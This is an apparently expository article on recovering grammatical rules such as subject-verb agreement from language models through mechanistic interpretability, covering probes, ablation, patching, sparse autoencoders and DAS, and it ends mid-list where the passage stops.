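# Recovering grammatical rules from language models with mechanistic interpretability

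## Grammatical rules, transformers, and what recovering a rule would require

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next word of a text. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing without being given a grammar, yet its sentences are almost always grammatical. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain such behaviour by working out which parts of a network cause which predictions. Linguists in the generative tradition have been writing explicit rules for human languages since the 1950s. Researchers can therefore ask whether a language model contains anything like those rules.

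### What a generative rule is

A generative grammar is an explicit system of rules that defines which sentences a language allows and what structure each one has. Everaert, Huybregts and colleagues, in *Structures, Not Strings* (2015), describe English noun phrases with just two rules:

- NP → Det N (PP)
- PP → Prep NP

The arrow means "consists of". A noun phrase (NP) consists of a determiner such as "the" and a noun, optionally followed by a prepositional phrase (PP). A prepositional phrase consists of a preposition and a noun phrase. Applying the NP rule, then the PP rule, then the NP rule again produces "the keys to the cabinet".

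The PP rule introduces a new noun phrase, which can contain another prepositional phrase, and so on, as in "the keys to the cabinet in the office of the director". Linguists call this recursion, meaning that an operation applies again to its own output. It lets two short rules cover an unlimited number of phrases. One could instead write a list of patterns, with one for "Det N", another for "Det N Prep Det N", and a longer one for each further preposition. A long enough list fits any finite collection of phrases as well as the rules do, but it doesn't cover phrases longer than its longest pattern.

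Rules also group words. "The keys to the cabinet" is a constituent, a group that the grammar treats as one unit. The word "they" can replace it, and it can move as a block, as in "It is the keys to the cabinet that I lost". In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the words "cabinet are on" are adjacent but do not form a constituent. Grouping also affects meaning. In "a blue striped suit", the suit is blue and striped if "blue" combines with "striped suit", but it has blue stripes if "blue" combines with "striped" first.

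Some phrases appear away from the place where listeners interpret them. In "Guess which book John read", "which book" is the object of "read" but comes before it, leaving a gap after the verb. Linguists call this displacement, or movement. In the minimalist program, the more recent form of Noam Chomsky's theory, a single operation called Merge both groups units and moves them. Merge takes two units, X and Y, and forms the set {X, Y} without changing either.

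*The Algebraic Structure of Morphosyntax* (2025) compares the process to work on a scratchpad that starts with loose words and ends with one finished structure. For "the keys to the cabinet", the scratchpad starts with five words. Merge joins "the" and "cabinet", then joins the result to "to", then to "keys", and finally to the other "the", leaving one object after four steps. Each step is an instance of External Merge, which combines two separate objects and so lowers the number of objects by one (*Mathematical Structure of Syntactic Merge*, 2023). Internal Merge joins part of an existing object to the whole, so the number stays the same. Applied to "John read which book", it yields {which book, {John read which book}}. English speakers pronounce only the higher of the two copies of "which book", and the silent copy is the gap.

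Several generative frameworks reject movement and handle these sentences by other means. They still state their rules over constituents, and this structure dependence is the property that matters most for language models. The usual illustration is subject–verb agreement. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, set out the problem for neural networks with the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". Two candidate rules, to which McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, gave names, would choose the verb as follows:

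- AGREE-RECENT: the verb agrees with the most recent noun.
- AGREE-SUBJECT: the verb agrees with its subject, or more exactly with the head of the subject, the noun that fixes the number of the whole phrase.

After "the keys", both rules give "are". After "the keys to the cabinet", AGREE-RECENT agrees with "cabinet" and gives "is", while AGREE-SUBJECT still gives "are". Linguists call a noun like "cabinet" an attractor because it comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number.

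Changing the linear rule to "agree with the first noun" gives the right verb form in the cabinet sentence, but not for both verbs in "The keys that the guard keeps are on the table". The first noun gives the right form for "are" and the wrong one for "keeps", while the nearest noun does the reverse. Counting words does not help either, because any number of them can come between a subject and its verb.

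Like agreement, the use of "anybody" depends on sentence structure. "Anybody" is a negative polarity item, a word that needs a licensing context such as negation. "The book I bought did not appeal to anybody" is grammatical, but "The book I did not buy appealed to anybody" is not, although "not" precedes "anybody" in both. Everaert and colleagues explain the contrast with a relation called c-command, which must hold between "not" and "anybody". One element c-commands another if neither contains the other and every constituent that contains the first also contains the second. In the ungrammatical sentence, "not" does not c-command "anybody" because the relative clause "I did not buy" contains only "not".

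### How a transformer predicts the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that handles text as a row of tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, gives the example of "linguistics", which OpenAI's GPT-3 splits into "ling", "u" and "istics". The model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. From then on every position in the text has its own running vector, the residual stream, and each layer of the network adds to it. In the notation of Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, slightly simplified, the update is

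h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

where h(i, l) is the vector for token i after layer l, a is the contribution of the layer's attention heads, and f is the contribution of its MLP, the part of the layer that contains the neurons.

Attention heads carry information from one position to another. A head computes a "query" vector from the current position, and a "key" and a "value" vector from that position and each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the larger the weight on the corresponding value. The weights add up to one. The head applies a linear map to the weighted average of the values and adds the result to the current position's stream. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads each, or 9,216 heads in all.

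MLP neurons work on each position separately. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the incoming vector, passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the result. For example, a neuron could activate when the incoming vector encodes a plural subject, and add a vector that makes "are" more likely. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

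This design limits how agreement could work. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model computes its prediction from the vector at "cabinet", which started as the embedding of a singular noun. MLP neurons have no access to other positions, so if the model favours "are" because of "keys", attention heads must have moved that information to "cabinet", either directly or through a position in between. The architecture doesn't mark "keys" as the head of the subject, so selecting it must depend on the learned weights.

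Rai and colleagues compare mechanistic interpretability to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program. Researchers often present the result as a circuit, a small set of components and connections that accounts for one behaviour. A well-known example, unrelated to grammar, consists of two attention heads that continue repeated text. Suppose the name "Dursley", split into "D", "urs" and "ley", occurs early in a passage that now ends in "D". One head has already recorded, at the position of "urs", that "D" came just before. The other head finds that position and copies "urs" forward as the prediction. This algorithm can be stated in a sentence or two, and the aim is to do the same for agreement.

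### Why grammatical behaviour leaves the algorithm open

Before looking inside a model, researchers check that it behaves grammatically. The standard method uses minimal pairs, two sentences that differ only in the property under study, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. This is a better test than asking the model whether a sentence is grammatical, because the answer would also depend on whether the model can interpret the word "grammatical".

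Probability is not grammaticality, of course, and linguists have objected to the method on those grounds. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, reply with a small model of where sentences come from. A speaker has a message m and expresses it either correctly (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0). The probability of a string s is then

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

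summed over all messages and both values of g. Say that errors occur with a small probability ε and that there are K possible errors at each step. Ignoring unlikely messages, the correct sentence has a probability of about P(m)(1 − ε), and a version with one particular error has about P(m)(1 − ε)ε/K. Divide one by the other and P(m) cancels, which leaves K/ε. So a comparison within a pair isolates the error, provided that both sentences express the same message. Without that condition it fails. GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", and the likely reason is that people seldom write about several moons.

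The best-known collection of such pairs for English is *BLiMP*, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019). It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, generated from templates, and covers twelve phenomena, including agreement, filler–gap dependencies (the link between a displaced phrase and its gap) and polarity items. The majority vote of human raters matched the labels 96.4% of the time. Current models do well on tests of this kind in many languages. *BLiMPPI* (2026), a newer benchmark for polarity items, reports that a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scores 91% to 99% on the multilingual benchmark MultiBLiMP in Icelandic, Armenian, Greek, Slovak, Urdu and Dutch. On polarity items in the same languages, it scores 84% to 98%.

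Such scores are weaker evidence about the rule than one might hope. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) notes that BLiMP's templates often produce sentences with little structural variety, and a shortcut that works for one template will work for all thousand of its pairs. Ordinary text is even easier to handle with shortcuts. Linzen and colleagues trained a network on only the nouns of each sentence, in order, and it still predicted the verb's number correctly in about 95% of cases from Wikipedia. Most subjects are close to their verbs, so most sentences do not test the structural rule.

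McCoy and colleagues made the same point by experiment. They trained small networks on sentences where AGREE-SUBJECT and AGREE-RECENT coincide. One was a conventional network that reads one word at a time, and another received the correct tree for every sentence. Both reached median accuracies of 96% or more on this kind of sentence, so these scores could not distinguish them. On new sentences where the rules disagree, the tree-based network inflected the main verb correctly 94% of the time, while the conventional one almost never did.

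More varied test sentences help, which is why researchers include attractors. But even a complete record of which strings a system accepts would not show how it groups the symbols in them. Everaert and colleagues describe two grammars that generate the same strings, some number of a's followed by equally many b's. For "aabb", one grammar treats "abb" as a constituent and the other "aab". Researchers need another kind of evidence to learn which grouping a system uses, and with a neural network they can at least examine the internal computation directly.

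### What a recovered rule would have to show

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that has not yet passed peer review, distinguishes locating a circuit from confirming that the circuit implements a rule that generalises. There are several stages between the two, and a study can succeed at one and fail at the next. The list below runs from the weakest requirement to the strongest. Linguists and philosophers disagree about whether a mechanism that met all these requirements would count as a grammatical rule, but a mechanism that fails the early requirements is hardly a candidate.

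1. The model encodes the grammatical variable. For agreement the variable is the number of the subject, singular or plural. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to read it from the model's vector at "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet". The test sentences have to include attractors, or else the probe may pick up the number of the nearest noun. Even a good probe proves little. As Millière stresses, a probe can find information that plays no part in the model's prediction, and a powerful probe can learn the task by itself from its training labels.

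2. The model uses the variable. Suppose that researchers change the internal vectors while the model processes "The keys to the cabinet", so that they encode a singular subject and otherwise stay as they were. If the model now prefers "is", the encoded number contributes to the choice of verb. If it still prefers "are", the probe found something idle, or the model has a second route to the answer. The phrase "otherwise stay as they were" carries a lot of weight here. A change that also turns "keys" into "key", with everything else the model has stored about that word, shows that the noun matters and leaves open whether number as such does.

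3. One mechanism serves new words and new constructions. A grammar has one agreement rule, which covers "the keys are", "the authors near the senator write" and "Where are the keys?". A model could get all of these right with separate devices for "is/are" and "has/have", for common nouns and rare ones, for statements and questions. That would be the counterpart of the list of noun-phrase patterns, correct as far as it goes and no rule. To exclude it, researchers find the mechanism on one set of sentences and test it on others with different vocabulary, word frequencies and sentence patterns. A thousand pairs from a single template amount to roughly one test.

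4. The operation depends on structure and applies recursively. A mechanism might pass every earlier test and still do nothing more than copy the number of the first noun. Sentences like "The keys that the guard keeps are on the table" expose it, because each verb needs a different noun. Recursion asks for more: in "The keys that the guard who the prisoners fear keeps are on the table", three subjects have to find three verbs, and the same operation should pair them at every level. Human readers stumble over that sentence too, so a breakdown at some depth does not by itself refute the rule. Generative linguists have always distinguished the rules a speaker knows from the memory and time available for applying them, much as a person who knows how to multiply will fail at twenty-digit numbers without paper. It would count against recursion, however, if a model handled one level of embedding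 with one set of components and the next level with an unrelated set.

5. A written statement of the algorithm predicts new cases, errors included. Having found the parts, researchers should be able to write down what they compute, in words or as a short program, and give the statement to someone who has never seen the model. That person should then be able to forecast its choices on fresh sentences. Imagine that the statement reads: "Use the number of the latest noun, skipping any noun phrase that follows a preposition or the word 'that'." It predicts the correct "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" and after "The keys that the guard keeps". It also predicts a wrong "is" after "The keys the guard keeps", where the speaker has left out "that". If the model goes wrong there and succeeds on the other two, the statement has earned some trust, even though it is not a rule of English. "The model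 agrees the verb with its subject" predicts no errors at all, and so it cannot be the full description of a model that makes them.

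## How interventions locate grammatical information in a model

Probes test whether a model encodes a grammatical variable, and interventions test whether it uses the variable. Most interventions start from a pair of sentence beginnings such as:

- base: "The key to the cabinet", which "is" should follow
- source: "The keys to the cabinet", which "are" should follow

The base and source beginnings are both grammatical, whereas each pair in BLiMP includes an ungrammatical sentence. Researchers run the model on the base, change an internal value, and measure how much the model's preference for "is" shrinks. They often take the new value from a run on the source.

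### Probes

A probe changes nothing in the model. The most common kind, a linear probe, learns a weight vector a and a constant c from vectors labelled with the number of the subject, and computes

P(plural | x) = σ(a · x + c)

where x is the model's vector and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe labels vectors from new sentences correctly, those vectors contain the subject's number in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

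A probe can extract grammatical information from a model that the model itself may never use. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) points out that most earlier studies of grammatical number relied on probes alone, so they could not tell whether the models used what the probes found. The paper calls an encoding that a model does use a "functional encoding", and researchers have to intervene on the model to find one.

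### Mean ablation and necessity

Interventions need a measure of the model's preference. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, use the agreement gap, averaged over many pairs:

G = ln P("is") − ln P("are")

If "is" has a probability of 0.55 and "are" has 0.01, the gap between their log probabilities is ln 55, or about 4. When a model handles agreement correctly, the gap on the base input, G(b), is positive and the gap on the source input, G(s), is negative.

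In mean ablation, researchers first compute the average output of a component, such as an attention head, over a set of singular and plural sentences. They then run the model on the base sentence, replace the head's output with that average, and let the rest of the network run. The average is the same whatever the subject, so the head no longer passes information specific to this sentence to later layers. Setting the output to zero would be simpler, but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that zeros can produce activations unlike any the network normally has.

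Necessity is the share of the gap that disappears:

Necessity = (G(b) − G(ablated)) / G(b)

If the gap falls from 4 to 2, the head is 50% necessary.

A head with low necessity may still contribute, because a second head may carry the same information and make up for its loss. High necessity is ambiguous too. When Yao and colleagues ablated the first layer's MLP at the subject in Pythia-1B, the average loss on the correct verb rose by 0.82, equivalent to cutting the verb's probability by more than half. Ablating the sixth layer's MLP in the same way made almost no difference. Ablation can't show whether the first layer builds the number feature, as Yao and colleagues suggest, or whether later layers depend on its output for other reasons.

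### Activation patching and sufficiency

Activation patching replaces the average with a value from the source sentence. Researchers run the model on the source and store a component's activation. They run it on the base, overwrite the same component at the same position with the stored value, and measure the output. For a component n and an output measure m, the effect is

effect(n) = m(base, with n set to its source value) − m(base)

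*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "The teacher" and "The teachers", with ln P("are") − ln P("is") as the measure. A large effect means the neuron strongly influences the choice between the two verbs.

Yao and colleagues convert the effect into a percentage by comparing it with what happens when the model reads the source sentence itself:

Sufficiency = (G(b) − G(patched)) / (G(b) − G(s))

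Suppose G(b) is 4 and G(s) is −4. If patching a head lowers the gap on the base to −2, the gap has moved 6 out of a possible 8, so the head is 75% sufficient. At 50%, the model would give "is" and "are" equal probability.

Researchers can repeat the experiment at every layer and position to see where the information travels. Number has to be somewhere in the residual stream at every layer, since information from the input can only pass between layers through the stream. The positions where a patch works therefore trace a route from "key" to the verb, but they don't show which components put the information there. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, patch individual heads and MLP blocks because two constructions could produce similar residual vectors through different heads.

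A successful patch shows that the component carries some difference between the two sentences that affects the predicted verb. The patch transfers every difference the component carries, not only grammatical number.

The choice of sentence pair also limits what patching can find. "Key" and "keys" are both subjects, so any activations that mark them as subjects will be much the same in both runs, and swapping them has little effect. The experiment can trace the subject's number to the verb and still miss the components that select "key" over "cabinet", even though that selection is the important part of AGREE-SUBJECT.

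### Path patching

Suppose that patching has identified a head at "cabinet" and some neurons at "key". The neurons may act on the verb through that head or by another route. Path patching tests one connection at a time. The version in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which traced a circuit in GPT-2, measures the influence of a head h on a later component r as follows:

1. Store the activations from a run on each sentence.
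2. Run the model on the base with h set to its source value and the other heads frozen at their base values. Record what r would compute from this input.
3. Run the model on the base once more, with only r set to the recorded value, and measure the change in output.

Freezing the other heads blocks every route from h to r that passes through one of them. The MLPs in between are recomputed, so the measured effect still includes routes that pass only through MLPs.

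*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) presents path patching as a general way to state and test claims about where a behaviour is located in a model. *The Same But Different* (2024), which compares models trained on different languages, notes that path patching by itself only identifies the important attention heads. To learn what a head does, researchers have to look at which words it attends to and what it outputs.

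Yao and colleagues use a related test to measure how much of a neuron's effect passes through a particular attention head. They patch the neuron from the source and record its sufficiency, then repeat the patch while holding the head at its base value. If sufficiency falls from 12% to 3%, then 9 of the 12 percentage points went through that head.

### Gradient attribution and relevance patching

Every patch requires another run of the model. Pythia-1B has 16 layers with 8,192 MLP neurons each, or 131,072 neurons at every position, so patching them one by one over hundreds of sentence pairs would be very slow. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

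estimated effect(n) = (n(source) − n(base)) × gradient of m with respect to n

The gradient, computed on the base sentence, is the rate at which the output measure changes as the neuron's activation changes. If a neuron's activation is 2 on the base sentence and 5 on the source sentence, and the gradient is −0.5, the estimated effect is (5 − 2) × −0.5 = −1.5. Estimating the effect for every neuron in the network requires only one run on each sentence and one backward pass, the calculation that also produces gradients in training.

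The estimate assumes that the gradient is constant between 2 and 5. Networks are nonlinear, so the gradient can change over that range, and the true effect may be very different from −1.5. Integrated gradients addresses this by averaging the gradient over several points between the two activations, often ten, which takes correspondingly more computation.

Relevance patching (RelP) still uses a single backward pass, but changes how that pass treats the model's nonlinear operations, leaving the forward pass unchanged. For example, a neuron's activation function in effect multiplies its input by a factor that depends on the input. RelP holds this factor constant at its value on the base sentence. It does the same with attention weights and with the scaling that normalises each vector.

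*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of estimating the effects of activation patching, attribution patching and RelP, with true activation patching. The test used 100 pairs of sentences like "After Ben and Ann went to the park, Ben gave a book to", where the next word should be "Ann". For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with true patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP did better across a range of models with up to seven billion parameters, though its advantage was smaller for attention outputs.

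RelP treats attention weights as constants, so it ignores any effect a component has on the verb by changing where a head attends. This is one obvious way for a model to pick out the subject, so RelP can miss components that matter for syntax. Yao and colleagues use RelP scores only to generate hypotheses. They rank all the neurons, which takes about 40 seconds per position on one graphics processor for 400 examples, and then test the leading candidates by ablation and patching. These tests help rule out false candidates, but neurons that RelP ranks too low are never tested.

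### Sparse autoencoders and feature circuits

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes a list of influential neurons hard to interpret. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer other units to work with. An SAE is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's vector x as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f is a number measuring how active that feature is. The vector b is a constant, and ε is the part that the dictionary does not capture. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises large activations, so most of the f's are zero for any given vector. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on a small model, Pythia-70M, giving each SAE 64 times as many features as the vector has dimensions. The error term still accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance.

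To build a feature circuit, researchers treat each feature and each error term as a component of the model, estimate its effect on the predicted verb with integrated gradients, and keep the components whose effect is above a threshold. They estimate the effects of connections between components in the same way. A person then labels each feature according to the words that activate it or the predictions it promotes. For example, one feature might respond to plural nouns and another to the start of a relative clause.

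Two scores measure how good a circuit is:

Faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness = (m(M without C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the result for the full model, m(C) the result with everything outside the circuit mean-ablated, and m(∅) the result with everything ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. Confusingly, the ideal completeness is 0, because nothing outside the circuit should be able to do the task. If the full model scores 4, the circuit alone 3, and the fully ablated model 0, faithfulness is 0.75. Yao and colleagues preferred sufficiency because "everything outside the circuit" is hard to define when the circuit is a single head.

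Marks and colleagues found that fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance on agreement, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This comparison makes the features look more efficient than they are, because each error term counts as one unit even though it is a whole vector, and the model's performance collapses when the residual stream's error terms are removed.

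The size of a neuron circuit also depends on which activations are counted as neurons. Earlier comparisons used MLP outputs, which mix all the neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the activations before that mixing step and got circuits about 100 times smaller. With RelP in place of integrated gradients, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, on a par with SAE features and without an error term. The evidence is narrow, with four sentence templates and 40 test pairs for each, but it raises doubt about whether finding a small agreement circuit requires an SAE. The main remaining argument for features is that people may find them easier to interpret. Crowdworkers in a study by Marks and colleagues rated them as more interpretable than neurons.

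### DAS and the odds score

Features and neurons are defined without reference to grammar. Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), starts with a grammatical variable and searches for directions in the model's vectors that behave like it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed set of coordinates. The patch replaces the vector's values along chosen directions and leaves the rest unchanged.

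The studies of syntax mostly use a single direction. Let b be the model's vector on the base sentence, s its vector on the source, and a the chosen direction, with a length of 1. The new vector is

b′ = b + (s · a − b · a) a

The products s · a and b · a measure how far each vector extends along a. The formula adds their difference to b in the direction of a.

For example, in two dimensions, let a = (0.6, 0.8), b = (2, 1) and s = (1, 8). Then b · a = 2 and s · a = 7, so the formula adds (7 − 2) × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) to b, which gives b′ = (5, 5). This vector has the source's value of 7 along a and the same value as b at right angles to a.

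To find the direction a, researchers start with a random direction and freeze the model's weights. They apply the intervention to many pairs of sentences and adjust a by gradient descent so that the source's continuation becomes more likely. A linear probe also learns a direction, but it learns to predict a label from the vector, and its training doesn't use the direction's effect on the model's output.

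Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, use DAS on pairs like this one:

- base: "I know that the man liked", which continues with "him"
- source: "I know who the man liked", which continues with a full stop

If DAS finds a direction that represents the dependency between "who" and the gap after "liked", the intervention should make the full stop more likely after the base, even though the base contains no "who".

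To measure the change, Boguraev and colleagues use the odds score of Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*. Write P for the probabilities before the intervention and P′ for those after it, all on the base sentence:

odds score = ln [P(base word) / P(source word)] + ln [P′(source word) / P′(base word)]

Suppose the intervention lowers the probability of "him" from 0.20 to 0.04 and raises that of the full stop from 0.05 to 0.16. The score is ln(0.20/0.05) + ln(0.16/0.04) = ln 4 + ln 4 = 2.77. The first term measures the original preference for "him", and the second measures the new preference for the full stop.

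A score of zero means no effect. An intervention that left the two continuations equally likely would score ln 4, or 1.39, so a positive score doesn't by itself mean that the model has changed its choice. The odds score averaged over many pairs is the numerator of sufficiency. Sufficiency divides this average by the shift that the real source sentence would cause, which makes it easier to compare models with strong and weak preferences.

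The score needs a change for negative polarity items such as "any". The usual alternative, "some", is often acceptable with or without a licensor, so its probability is little evidence about licensing. Kumon and Yanaka therefore measure only the probability of "any" in both sentences. Suppose this probability is 0.10 after the sentence with "no" and 0.01 after the one without. Patching from the second sentence into the first lowers the 0.10 to 0.02, and patching the other way raises the 0.01 to 0.05. Their score is ln(0.10/0.01) + ln(0.05/0.02) = ln 25, or 3.22.

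A high score for a direction is stronger evidence than a high score for a whole activation, since the intervention changes only one number, but it does not show what that number stands for. For example, in the paper that introduced DAS, a representation that seemed to encode whether one word entails another could be broken down into representations of the individual words. DAS can also find a direction that changes the output even though the model does not normally use it.

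For algorithms with several variables, researchers use a related score called interchange intervention accuracy. They write down a candidate algorithm, change one of its variables, make the matching change in the network, and compare the two outputs. As *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains, a score of 1 for every variable means that all the interventions had the same effect on the algorithm and the network, though a different algorithm might also score 1.

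### CausalGym: seven ways to find a direction

*CausalGym* is also a benchmark. It tests how well different methods find directions that control grammatical behaviour. Its tasks come from SyntaxGym, an older collection of syntactic tests for language models, whose suites have fewer than 50 items each and include ungrammatical sentences. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts kept the grammatical versions and recombined their parts into large numbers of pairs, such as "The author near the senators" (followed by "is") and "The authors near the senators" (followed by "are").

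The resulting 29 English tasks include agreement, polarity items and filler–gap dependencies. They exclude two suites on centre embedding, where one clause sits in the middle of another, because those suites did not yield pairs of grammatical sentences. The tasks therefore lack some of the sentences that would be most useful for testing recursion.

The benchmark covers nine Pythia models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each task, every method uses 400 training pairs and produces a direction at every layer and at each of several positions in the sentence. The researchers insert each direction a into the same formula, b + (s · a − b · a) a, and compute the odds score on 100 new pairs. They take the score at the best position in each layer and average these scores over the layers.

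DAS and the linear probe find their directions as described above. Difference in means subtracts the average vector of one class of sentences from that of the other. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects that difference for how the vectors vary within each class. Two other methods don't use labels. K-means sorts the vectors into two clusters and uses the direction between their centres, while principal component analysis (PCA) uses the direction in which the vectors vary most. A random direction serves as the baseline.

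| Method | Odds score, Pythia-1B | Selectivity, Pythia-1B | Odds score, Pythia-6.9B | Selectivity, Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference in means | 3.17 | 3.09 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| k-means | 2.13 | 1.85 | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| PCA | 2.07 | 1.78 | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| LDA | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

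DAS has by far the highest odds scores. A score of 3.66 means the odds of the source word rose about 39-fold, and a score of 10.74 means they rose about 46,000-fold. But DAS is the only method that trains on the model's output, so it might succeed just by finding some direction that produces the desired word.

To check, the researchers replaced the two continuations in each task with "dog" and "give", which are unrelated to the sentences' grammar. Selectivity is the odds score on the real task minus the score on this arbitrary one. The linear probe has the highest selectivity in every model with at least 160 million parameters, and in the largest model DAS also scores below difference in means. The probe finds the same direction in both tasks, because changing the output words doesn't change how the sentences are grouped, but DAS can search for a new direction that promotes "dog". The researchers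 conclude that much of DAS's lead on the real task seems to come from the power of its search.

All seven methods use the same one-dimensional intervention, so *CausalGym* does not compare DAS with RelP, sparse autoencoders or attention-head patching.

Later studies of syntax have borrowed from CausalGym. Boguraev and colleagues adopted its template style, one-dimensional DAS and odds score, and cited its ranking of methods as one reason for choosing DAS. They added a control task with the same two continuations as the filler–gap sentences, "him" and a full stop, but in which the choice depends on whether the verb takes an object. If a direction learned from filler–gap sentences merely promoted full stops, it would also work on the control task.

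Yao and colleagues adapted the agreement templates to use only nouns and verbs that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary. They relied mainly on RelP, ablation and patching, and used DAS to narrow down what information a single head carries. Kumon and Yanaka kept a version of the odds score but went back to activation patching, which needs no training and so cannot overfit to a particular set of sentences.

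## The circuit for subject–verb agreement

Research on how language models compute agreement began with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the standard design before transformers. An LSTM reads one word at a time and has no attention heads, so when it reaches the verb in "The keys to the cabinet are", it cannot look back at "keys". It must have kept the subject's number in memory while reading "cabinet".

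### Number units in an LSTM

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied an LSTM trained on Wikipedia. They set each of its 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and checked whether the network still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. Two units stood out:

- Without unit 776, accuracy on sentences like "The boys near the car greet the guy" fell from 92% to 48%.
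- Without unit 988, accuracy on sentences like "The boy near the cars greets the guy" fell from 87% to 54%.

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Removing unit 776 greatly reduced accuracy only when the subject was plural, and removing unit 988 did so only when it was singular.

The value C that a unit stores after word t is

C(t) = f(t) · C(t−1) + i(t) · N(t)

where N is a candidate value based on the current word, and the gates f and i are numbers between 0 and 1. To carry the number of "boys" past "car", unit 776 needs a high i at "boys". After that it needs a low i, which keeps "car" out, and a high f, which preserves the stored value. The gates of both units followed this pattern, except that i stayed partly open for one word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that the delay helps with compound nouns such as "car keys", where the second noun carries the number.

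Ablating any single unit did little harm on short sentences such as "The boy greets the guy". Other units also carry number, but they track only the most recent noun, so they lose the number of an earlier noun such as "boys" when the network reads a later one such as "car". The network thus combined something like AGREE-RECENT, which is enough for short sentences, with a separate memory for longer ones.

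That memory is useful only if its gates open at the subject and stay closed at other nouns. In a separate search for units that track sentence structure, Lakretz and colleagues found one, unit 1150, whose activity encodes whether an embedded phrase separates the main subject from its verb. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) notes that the unit followed this dependency consistently across constructions. It also has strong connections to the two number units. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the network uses syntactic information to control its memory of number. If they are right, unit 1150 helps choose the noun, which is the hard part of AGREE-SUBJECT.

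### Adjacent and separated subjects in transformers

In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson and colleagues (2021) looked for neurons involved in subject–verb agreement in transformers. They tested five sizes of GPT-2, Transformer-XL and XLNet on six sentence structures. They replaced each neuron's activation with the value it would have had if the subject were switched between singular and plural, and measured how much the verb probabilities changed.

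In GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, the effects followed two patterns. When the verb came directly after its subject, as in "The athlete confuses", the effects grew steadily towards the last layers. When anything came between them, even a single adverb, the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then dropped to zero at the end. Finlayson and colleagues took the two patterns as evidence of two mechanisms, much like the short-range and long-range units in the LSTM. XLNet showed a single pattern for all structures. The researchers conjecture that this is because XLNet's training presents the words of its sentences in many different orders.

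Some of the difference between the two patterns across layers may come from the architecture, so the patterns don't require two learned procedures. When the verb directly follows the subject, GPT-2 predicts it at the subject's own position, where even neurons in the last layer can affect the output. When other words intervene, an attention head first has to carry the subject's number forward, and a last-layer neuron at the subject acts too late to affect the verb.

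The same experiments showed that the number of words between subject and verb matters less than the kind. Prepositional phrases and relative clauses weakened GPT-2's preference for the correct verb, but one or two adverbs did not, even though "openly and deliberately" has as many words as "behind the cars".

Finlayson and colleagues also tried to analyse GPT-2's attention heads but got no consistent results. Since neurons process each position separately, their study did not show how information about the subject's grammatical number reaches the verb.

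### How few components are enough

Later studies asked how small an agreement circuit can be. The feature circuits of Marks and colleagues have fewer than 250 nodes in both Pythia-70M and Google's Gemma-2-2B, according to Yao and colleagues. The circuits of about 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B come from the same benchmark, which has four types of sentence beginning:

- "The parents" (followed by "are")
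- "The secretaries near the cars" (followed by "have")
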